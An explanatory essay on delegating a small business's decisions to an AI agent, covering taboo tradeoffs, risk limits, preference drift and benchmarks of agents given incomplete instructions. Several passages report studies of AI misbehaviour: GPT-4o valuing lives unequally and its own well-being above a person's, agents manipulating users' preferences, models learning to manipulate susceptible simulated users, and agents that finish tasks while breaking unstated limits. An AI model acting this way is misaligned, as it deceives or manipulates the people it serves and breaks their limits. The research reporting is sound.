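| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
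|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were least outraged (1.51) when Robert immediately chose Johnny over the money, and most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. Even when he saved Johnny, they judged him more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time first.

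Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that for some values, "to compare is to destroy". A parent who seriously considers how much money her child is worth has already failed to treat the child as a parent should. Participants who read about the taboo choice also said they were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to reaffirm the value.

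Participants were reacting to a short story that didn't mention that better equipment might save other children. If it had, the same choice might have looked tragic to them. A real administrator who thought about it for a week might be trying to estimate how many children the equipment could save.

### Accepting a risk of one in ten million

People who say they would never accept a harm often accept a small chance of it. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from occasional stomach aches to deaths and extinctions, and the benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The researchers counted a value as protected if the person said that the wheat was acceptable only with no harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, people approved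 the wheat in these shares of cases:

| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values were much more cautious, but they still responded to probability. They may have treated a chance of one in ten million as zero. That can't fully explain the results of a further experiment with 52 people, in which acceptance also depended on how many instances of harm might occur. A person who holds a value absolutely should object to one extinction as firmly as to many.

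Thinking of exceptions also weakened people's refusals. Baron and Leshner challenged some of people's values by asking them to imagine a benefit great enough to justify an act, such as causing a species of fish to die out. The share of these values that people treated as protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for unchallenged values hardly changed.

The way a tradeoff is described can have a similar effect. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (McGraw and Tetlock, 2005) studied how relationships affect whether people accept an exchange. It used invented scenarios, which may make social norms stand out more than they do in life. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock,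 2012) found that openly commercial marketing by religious and health organisations can distress consumers, and examined when language about communal sharing helps.

But wording doesn't sway everyone. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people chose between options in environmental scenarios, with the same outcomes described either positively or negatively. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values, but not people with strong ones. So the baker's answer may be steadier on a subject she feels strongly about than on her price for an hour's work, which she may construct while answering.

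### Whether a value that bends was for sale

An agent shouldn't infer from the small risks people take that everybody has a price. Suppose the baker drives to the mill to save €10 on flour, with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Dividing €10 by that chance gives €100 million for a certain death, but she wouldn't run someone over for €100 million. The calculation takes a rate that holds for a tiny risk in ordinary life and applies it to a deliberate killing, much as the agent with the second shop applied €30 an hour to an 80-hour week.

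Baron and Leshner suggest measuring people's values by extrapolating from small amounts in this way, but they leave open whether people would accept the result. They add that someone who violates a value may regret the act and still hold the value. They think a protected value that yields to a challenge can remain strong, because the person may still require a very large benefit before giving it up.

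They challenge such values because governments can't spend everything on one good. A person who says that nothing could justify cutting down a rainforest may not have thought about a cure for malaria, so it is fair to ask her to think again. An agent with a mandate to increase profits has a different reason to ask, and it could keep trying counterexamples and new descriptions until the baker agreed. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that she accepts the tradeoff. The agent would do better to describe the choice once, plainly, and treat a refusal as her answer.

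### One thousand cakes

Suppose the baker has told her agent never to let the bakery seriously harm a customer. The simplest way to represent this instruction is as a *fixed limit*, which rules out certain acts no matter how much good they would do.

If each cake for a customer with an allergy has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious reaction, and the bakery sells 100 of them a year, it will sell 1,000 in ten years. The chance that all 1,000 are harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one serious reaction is therefore 63%. (This assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depended on whether one sack of flour contained almonds, the total risk could be much lower.)

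An agent that checked each cake separately against a limit of 0.1% would approve them all. A stricter limit reduces the total risk:

| Highest risk allowed for each act | Chance of at least one harm in 1,000 acts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 1% |
| None | 0%, but hardly any act is allowed |

A limit of zero would also forbid delivering bread by van or lighting the oven. A limit of 0.001% looks safe for 1,000 acts, but if the business grows and the agent approves 100,000, the chance of at least one harm is back to 63%. The baker may not think to warn the agent about this. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports a weak tendency for people with protected values to be less concerned about the number of acts involved. Baron and Leshner note that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency.

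The agent could instead set a limit on total risk over the whole mandate and keep a running total, as it could for acts that are hard to undo. Someone must then choose the limit, and the agent may use it up on early orders that hardly matter.

Fixed limits can also conflict. If the baker will never endanger a customer or dismiss her head baker, the agent has no permitted plan when the head baker refuses to clean the mixer. People seem to manage such conflicts better than an agent following two absolute rules would. Baron and Leshner asked participants to choose between cuts to two government programmes that the participants had called protected. In 66% of cases, participants didn't think it immoral to sacrifice either programme for the other.

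### A harm that costs ten million euros

The other way to represent the baker's rule is to give a serious reaction a *very large weight*, such as a loss of €10 million. A 0.1% chance of a reaction then counts as a loss of €10,000, so the agent would refuse to bake a cake that earned €20. It would accept the cake only if the chance were below two in a million, which keeps the total risk over 1,000 cakes below 0.2%.

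This works well while the bakery is small. But suppose it becomes a chain, and the agent finds a way to save 50 cents on each of 30 million cakes. The total saving is €15 million, so the agent would go ahead even if it were certain that the change would seriously harm one customer. An open-ended instruction to grow gives the agent more and more chances to make such a tradeoff, even though no single cake seems to involve one.

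Raising the weight creates the opposite problem. With a weight of €10 billion, the agent would pay up to €10 million to remove a 0.1% risk, and would spend all the baker's money on safety equipment. With an infinite weight, every plan with any risk is equally and infinitely bad, so the agent couldn't prefer a van with working brakes to one without. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that it isn't clear that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

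A weight on outcomes also doesn't capture the part of a protected value that concerns the person's own acts. In one of Baron and Leshner's scenarios, a clothing buyer can leave a supplier that employs 1,000 ten-year-olds for one that will put 100 other children to work. An agent that only counted working children would switch. Baron and Leshner found that people with more protected values were less willing to cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. The study that found no framing effects also found the opposite pattern, with participants tending to connect protected values with duties to act. An agent can't assume that a person follows either pattern without asking them.

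A combination would probably serve the baker better than either method alone. The agent could refuse to harm anyone knowingly, keep a running total of small risks, and consult her when the total approached a limit she had set. Setting that limit would be the one uncomfortable choice she had to make.

### Breaking a protected value without noticing

An agent can follow all these rules and still fail if it doesn't recognise a violation. Tetlock and colleagues asked 330 people to set the price of fire insurance for a homeowner in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. The company's figures supported a price of $1,000 there and $100 in the safest part of the city. Some participants then learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk area.

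An earlier questionnaire had classed 52 of the people as liberal on race, and 27 of them lowered their price. So did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. After learning one more fact, many of the liberals no longer accepted a calculation that had seemed routine.

An agent that set the bakery's delivery charges by neighbourhood might do something similar. Knowing the baker's tradeoff rates wouldn't help it notice the problem. It would need to know who lived where and that she would care. The split among the participants shows that it couldn't assume she would.

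### Lives and exchange rates in language models

If nobody gives the agent a limit or a weight, its choices may still imply one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer such rates from language models. They described two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, then calculated the utilities that best predicted the answers. To compare goods, they varied the number of units, *N*, and fitted the curve

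utility = *a* × ln *N* + *b*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each good. By this method, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), so the answers weren't random. When the models could answer freely on questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

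But the method can't detect a protected value, because it doesn't allow a refusal. A person who had to choose "A" or "B" when trading lives against money would also produce an exchange rate, even if she would have refused given the chance. And if a model picks whichever option comes first, averaging the results from both orders makes it look indifferent, when it may not have compared the options.

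Because the curve is logarithmic, it assumes that each further life counts for less, like each further unit of profit in the 90-unit example. If two goods have different values of *a*, their exchange rate changes with the quantity, so a rate such as ten to one holds only for some amounts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula can't measure the difference between one death and none, which is where a protected value matters most.

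Most of these comparisons are tragic tradeoffs between people, so they show little about how much money a model would accept for endangering a customer. The evidence is fairly good that GPT-4o's forced choices followed an ugly pattern, but much weaker that an agent would act on that pattern while running a bakery, where it could refuse, ask or look for a third option.

### Choices she would rather not be asked about

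The baker may sometimes want the agent to make a comparison so that she doesn't have to. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People chose more expensive, higher-quality items over equally appealing cheaper ones, searched less for lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. If the baker's father died, she might be grateful if the agent got the same coffin for €600 less without mentioning the saving.

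She might also prefer not to hear that the agent had stopped cleaning the mixer. In the first case, she would not object if she later read the whole record. In the second, not knowing lets her keep the money while still believing that she would never take it, just as delegation can let people profit from dishonesty they never asked for.

Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials who have to make taboo tradeoffs avoid blame by delaying, obscuring the choice or passing it to someone else. They expect openness to be the least effective way to escape criticism. The baker can pass the choice to an agent, but the agent may also keep a written record of its reasoning. If people judged the agent as they judged Robert, a page of calculations about the price of a customer's health could outrage them even if the agent then decided to clean the mixer. They might be more lenient because they expect a machine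 to calculate, or they might find it worse that a machine put a price on a life at all.

The penalties that participants considered for Robert were losing his job, other punishment and the end of a friendship. These penalties have little effect on software, so people are likely to get the blame. Tetlock and colleagues' theory predicts that observers will also condemn those who tolerate a taboo tradeoff, such as a baker who found out what the agent was doing and kept the savings. If she had told it not to ask her about such things, she would also be responsible for that instruction. A developer whose agent cut corners on safety without any such instruction would bear more of the responsibility.

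The agent can avoid much of this by asking her at the start which things it must never trade for money. She only has to list them, not put a price on them, so the question is less likely to offend her. If she says she would rather not know, the agent still has no permission to harm anyone.

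## Long-term studies of how people's preferences change

Even if an agent learned all the baker's tradeoff rates exactly in the first week of a ten-year mandate, some of them would probably be wrong by the tenth year. *Preference drift* is change in what a principal wants during the period of delegation. It would affect a complete ranking of every life the baker could lead as well as her price for an hour's work, so learning more at the start can't replace learning again later. How often the agent must relearn her preferences depends on how fast people change and whether they notice the change.

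### Whether people expect to change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a popular television show. In one study, 7,519 people described their current personalities. Some then described their personalities as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected them to be ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both cover the decade from 30 to 40.

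People predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. The same happened when 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security, and when 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. A baker who signs a ten-year lease because she loves her street may similarly be underestimating how much her preferences will change.

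This method's reliance on memory is an obvious weakness, and Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, wrote that data on actual change would make the illusion easier to believe. Quoidbach and colleagues had one set of such data, from 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seem to have remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the Americans who took the test twice were not the people who reported memories and predictions, and they answered a different questionnaire.

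*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, identifies a more serious problem. If a person scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction, her best single prediction is 50, which looks like a prediction of no change. Questions about favourites have the same problem. If the baker thinks each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, she expects two changes, but her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same.

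Readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data where they could, and the illusion largely disappeared. But the gap also appeared in a version to which his objection doesn't apply, where 1,163 people said how much they had changed and would change "as a person". So people may underestimate change a little, but not everyone does. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants remembered more change in their values than they expected, while Chinese participants remembered and expected about the same amount. Busseri and Harris (2020) report in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that most Americans in a long-term sample either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change.

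People can also be wrong about how they have changed. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* followed people for 13 years. On average, a partner's status and resources became more important to them, but they believed these had become less important. If an agent asks the baker each January whether anything has changed, she may sincerely give the wrong answer. The agent would do better to repeat its original questions and compare her new answers with her earlier ones.

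### What a yearly correlation of 0.9 leaves after ten years

Researchers usually measure stability by asking many people the same question twice and correlating the answers. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps their position relative to the others, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

Even a correlation of 0.9 after one year falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after two years and 0.35 after ten if it decays steadily. Suppose the baker rates her willingness to take risks at 9, where the average is 5. Ten years later, the agent's best guess would be 5 + 0.35 × 4 = 6.4, which is closer to the average than to her old answer.

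The correlation could also level off. Suppose 60% of the variation between people is permanent, and the rest fades by a quarter each year:

correlation after *t* years = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75*ᵗ*

| Years between answers | Steady decay | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

A study that lasted only a year couldn't tell the two patterns apart.

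For attitudes to risk, the evidence favours a decline in stability that levels off. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They fitted curves that could either level off or keep falling. Correlations between people's earlier and later responses fell substantially as the interval grew, but differences between people partly persisted.

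The model also separates real change from random error in the answers. *Reliability*, the share of the variation between people's answers that isn't random error, was 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often they did risky things, and only 0.25 for lotteries and similar tasks. The €10,000 gamble that an agent might use to measure the baker's risk aversion is one of these least reliable tasks.

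Unreliable questions make people look more changeable than they are. If people's true attitudes followed the levelling-off pattern in the table, their correlation after ten years would be 0.62, but a question with a reliability of 0.61 would show a correlation of only 0.38 (0.61 × 0.62). That looks like steady decay, although most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation would come from the question's unreliability. Combining five equally good questions with independent errors would raise the reliability to about 0.89, so the agent should ask several before it concludes that the person has changed.

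A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the baker's own attitude has stayed the same. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) points out in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that psychologists define stability by how people rank relative to one another, not by their individual levels. If a financial crisis made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, but an agent using the old figures would take too much risk for all of them. Schildberg-Hörisch describes risk preferences as moderately stable, changing over the course of life, after shocks and under temporary stress.

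Evidence on patience supports the same conclusion. Over two years, the economists Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger measured how roughly 1,400 people chose between money now and money later. The average hardly changed, although some individuals gave different answers over time.

### Wishes about medical treatment

An *advance directive* records which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to decide. It resembles a long mandate because others may act on it years later without being able to ask her.

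Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of patients' preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Seriously ill patients' preferences changed less than those of healthier older people.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It examined 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview, but did not detectably vary with the length of the study.

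More interviews catch more of the changes that a patient later reverses, but they also record more wrong answers. Suppose every patient has a fixed preference and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Then 18% of patients would appear to have changed their preference over two interviews, and 52% over seven.

*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* followed 104 people for one to three months. When asked to choose between care to prolong life and care for comfort, 81% gave the same answer after a month, and 68% gave the same answer throughout follow-up. Suppose the interviews were monthly and people's preferences never changed, but each answer had a 10% chance of misreporting them. About 82% would then give the same answer after a month, and about 72% throughout. The 10% rate is a guess that happens to fit, but it shows that answers could vary about this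 much with little real change in preferences.

Error can't easily explain all the changes in preference, though. In studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to change their preference to dying at home, and heart patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on recorded wishes. The baker's agent can usually leave decisions until they come up too, because she will be there to ask.

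### Four reasons for the same new answer

Suppose the baker has always refused to open on Sundays for an extra €250, and now she agrees. A survey would record only that her answer changed, but the agent needs to know why.

| What happened | How the agent should respond |
|---|---|
| Her son left home, so Sundays are less precious | Update other estimates that depended on his being there |
| She learned that her assistant can run the shop alone | Check that this is true, and return to the old answer if it isn't |
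| She came to care more about the bakery and less about rest | Ask again about other choices that depend on how much she values rest |
| The agent sent her a chart of lost Sunday profits every morning | Show her the old reasons and have someone else ask her |

In the first two rows, her values may not have changed. An agent that already knew how her hourly rate rises could work out that she would want €90 at 60 hours a week. It would need to learn something new about her week, but not about her values. Knowing more at the start therefore protects against some kinds of drift, but not against a change in what she cares about.

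These causes can also occur together. A baker whose son has left home may look for something else to care about and find it in the morning chart.

### An agent that changes the person it serves

Developers usually train an agent with a single *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" a person can be in. Her cognitive state at each step includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change it. The same action can therefore score well under one state's reward function and badly under another's.

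In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he dislikes this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it +100 each time. If the system adds up the scores he gives at the time, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him.

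Using the original Bob's scores would not always fix this fault. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| What the agent maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Each moment's score, by the person as she is then | It may pay to make her easier to please |
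| The whole period's score, by the person she ends up as | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The whole period's score, by the person as she started | It can block good changes, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Each moment's score, by the person she would have been without the agent | It gives up on helping her develop further, and may still influence her badly |
| Each moment's score, while leaving her development exactly as it would have been | Doing nothing may be all that is left |
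| The next step's score only | It achieves less and can still manipulate her in one step |
| The score by one version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose the version, and the agent may still move her away from it |
| An improvement that no version of her thinks is worse than having no agent | Doing nothing may again be all that is left |

The third row covers Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to write, and he would hate being a poet once he became one. Judged by his original values, the assistant would be right to keep pushing him.

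The model assumes that the agent already knows the preferences of every version of the baker and how its own actions would change them. So these faults would remain even if an agent knew the baker's complete global value structure at every age, because someone would still have to decide which age's values counted.

A longer planning horizon can give an agent more reason to influence people, because it can use slower methods and the benefits have more time to outweigh the initial losses. But a longer horizon can also reveal harm that a shorter one would miss. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes readers' trust over time, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Shortening the horizon, which helped against some other faults in training, therefore doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence.

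Carroll and colleagues use small, invented examples, though they note that flattery by language models and clickbait in recommender systems fit the pattern. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were susceptible to it, even when only 2% were, while treating the rest properly. The experiment measured attempts to win approval from simulated users, so it is weak evidence about how much an agent would change a real baker's values over ten years.

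### The young Russian and his land

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a conflict of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

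The baker could put her agent in the wife's position by telling it never to sell to a supermarket chain, even if she later asks it to. An agent that kept the promise could point out that she foresaw this request and answered it in advance. An agent that always followed her latest wish could never help her keep to an ideal when she weakened.

On the other hand, the older person may have learned something. The younger baker had never run a shop with a bad back, and the older one has to live with the decision. But having held both sets of values doesn't make her neutral. The converted Bob has also held both, and he prefers the set the system gave him.

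L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. A person deciding whether to have a child can't work out how much she would value being a parent, and she has no neutral way to choose between her present preferences and the ones she would have afterwards. Paul suggests that she can instead decide whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

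One reply is that she could ask other parents, or look at how satisfied they are. This would help more with the first difficulty than the second, since parents judge by values that parenthood may have given them. If the baker is wondering whether to adopt a child, or whether to give up the shop and move abroad, an agent could collect reports from people who have made that choice, but it shouldn't treat high average satisfaction as her answer.

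The case for holding the nobleman to his word is stronger than the case for holding the baker to hers, because the peasants would lose the land if his wife released him. The baker's refusal to sell might protect only her own idea of a good shop.

### January reviews, hospital visits and takeaway food

Reviewing a person's preferences on a fixed date catches slow changes that nobody has noticed. Half an hour each January would cost the baker about €15 at her ordinary rate. If her risk aversion had been 5 all along while the agent used 2, the mistake would have cost her the equivalent of about €21,000 of her savings over ten years. But an agent that rearranged her savings after every new answer would often be reacting to error in her answers. The agent could instead wait to make changes until several questions, or two annual reviews in a row, point the same way.

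Scheduled reviews will miss a sudden change that happens between them. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on patients' wishes, lists intervening events among the factors that studies have linked to change. So the baker could ask for an extra review after an illness, a birth, a divorce or a death. The agent could notice many of these events from her diary and bills, if she lets it read them.

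But the week after such an event is a bad time to change a ten-year plan. Murali and colleagues describe a study in which psychologically distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, some towards home and others towards an institution. After such an event, the agent could pause anything irreversible, ask the person what they want, and ask again a month or two later.

Waiting also helps to distinguish an impulse from a real change of values. If half of the remaining impulses fade each week, only one in sixteen is left after four weeks, while nearly all real changes of values last. The delay does little harm if she wants to sell a fund, but it could do a great deal if a buyer for the shop will wait only three days.

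Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some. If the assistant can never give in, she is bound by her first request even if her doctor's advice has changed. If it gives in at once, her first request was useless. She could instead say that the refusal lasts six months and that she can cancel it with two days' notice. The delay would keep her from acting on a brief craving but still let her change her mind after thinking it over.

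The young nobleman wouldn't have accepted two days' notice, because he wanted his commitment to hold even if his later self changed his mind after careful thought. The baker may want an equally firm commitment for someone else's sake, such as a promise that her head baker can take over the shop. She would do better to put that promise in a contract with the head baker than in an instruction to her agent, because the head baker could then hold her to it.

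## Controlled tests of agents given incomplete instructions

The baker's instructions will always leave something out, whether or not her preferences change. Researchers can study how agents handle this by deleting part of a complete set of instructions and comparing the agents' results with and without that part. In most of these tests, the missing part is a fact, such as which file to use, and the researchers know the right answer.

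### Deleting one item from a task an agent can do

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete tasks this way from three *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks. In MCP-Atlas an agent chooses and uses software tools, in TheAgentCompany it works for a simulated software firm, and in SWE-Bench Pro it repairs code. The researchers picked tasks that leading models could already do at least partly, so that a later failure would probably be due to the missing information.

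A language model then split each set of instructions into separate items and sorted them into four kinds. In the flour order, they might look like this:

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Whether she wants flour or only a list of quotes |
| Constraint | Rules, limits and thresholds | The limit of €250 |
| Input | Which data, file or tool to use | Which supplier account to order from |
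| Context | Background needed to understand the request | That "the usual" means strong white flour |

The model also gave each item two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how critical it was and one for how easily an agent could guess it. An item's priority for deletion was its criticality multiplied by one minus its guessability, so an essential item that any agent could guess scored zero. The researchers deleted one or two items from each task and ran agents on each edited task several times.

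The researchers classified each gap in the instructions by how the agent's runs turned out rather than by how serious the gap looked. A gap was *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if some runs succeeded but the runs ended in different states, and *benign* if every run succeeded in the same way. They excluded cases where the deletion had produced a different but complete task. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

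With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task on MCP-Atlas at least once in three tries. With one item missing from the instructions, it completed 60.5% of the tasks, and with two missing, 38.7%. When it could ask a simulated user questions, these figures rose to 73.7% and 80.6%. Pu and colleagues suggest that it gained more with two items missing because the user had more to tell it.

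The drops in performance would probably be smaller for ordinary requests, since half of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks were included because agents had always failed them without the missing item. Performance also depended on the kind of information missing: Claude Opus 4.5 could still do 92% of the tasks without a piece of context, compared with 37% to 42% without one of the other three kinds.

### How often agents ask

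Some models asked far more questions than others for the same benefit. These are results from MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Runs with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 15 |

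GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. The most common fault in all the models' questions was combining several into one.

Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. Told that the user was a busy executive whom it should hardly ever disturb, it asked 124 questions, which raised its score for partial progress by 16.7 points. Told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for each of the executive's 124. A sentence from the baker about how much she minds interruptions would give her agent a rough idea of how much of her time to trade for better work, and this model evidently responded to such a sentence.

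However, the same model may ask much more in one test than in another. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three of the same models on a smaller selection of tasks from TheAgentCompany. The models came in the same order, but all of them asked less:

| Model | Runs with a question, *LHAW* | Runs with a question, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* |
|---|---|---|
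| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The harness, meaning the software around the model, may explain part of the difference. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in four harnesses. With incomplete instructions, agents in one harness asked a question in 27% of runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three. A baker who switched harnesses might find that her agent consulted her three times as often, even with the same model and instructions.

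Gaps in an agent's instructions may also become apparent only after it starts work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents encounter missing and contradictory information as they explore the task. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some models were confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed the gap, while others noticed that they were unsure but made the mistake anyway. When researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking well, it improved at both asking and completing the tasks, and the improvement carried over between repairing code and querying databases.

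### When an answer comes too late

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly missing information loses its value as an agent works. They stopped agents from asking questions and had the user supply the information at a set point in the task, as if she had just remembered it. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries on MCP-Atlas.

| When the agent learned the missing item | Goal missing | Input missing |
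|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal soon has little work worth keeping, because nearly every step depends on the goal. Fewer steps depend on a particular file, and the agent may find the file itself.

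The results reported by Gulati and colleagues don't support the general claim in their summary that, after the halfway point, any kind of answer leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On TheAgentCompany, it made no clear difference when agents learned the goal. The samples were also small, and the results for missing goals came from only 18 combinations of model and task.

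These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the work was one or two actions. In a year of running a bakery, 10% would be about five weeks, and an agent might sign a lease on the second day or do nothing irreversible in that time. The baker's agent would probably do better to time its questions by how many steps depend on the answer, and how hard those steps are to undo, than by the share of time that has passed.

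Agents that could choose when to ask questions asked them late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. That may be early enough to ask which file to use, but it is late to ask whether the baker wants more profit or more customers.

### Finishing the job and breaking the rules

An agent tends to fail visibly when its instructions omit the goal. Omitting limits can be worse because the work still looks finished. Huang and colleagues tested this with 48 tasks and 20,160 runs, using models including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. They checked separately whether an agent finished the task and whether it kept to the limits in the complete instructions, including any they had deleted from the agent's version.

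| Instructions | Finished | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the limits, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke at least one limit. Answering the agents' questions would have done little to prevent this, because they rarely asked about limits. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points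 when the limits were missing.

An agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules. The 4.7% therefore doesn't measure how often agents would break a rule they could have guessed, such as not reading someone's private messages. But it does show that finishing a task is no evidence that the agent respected what its principal cared about.

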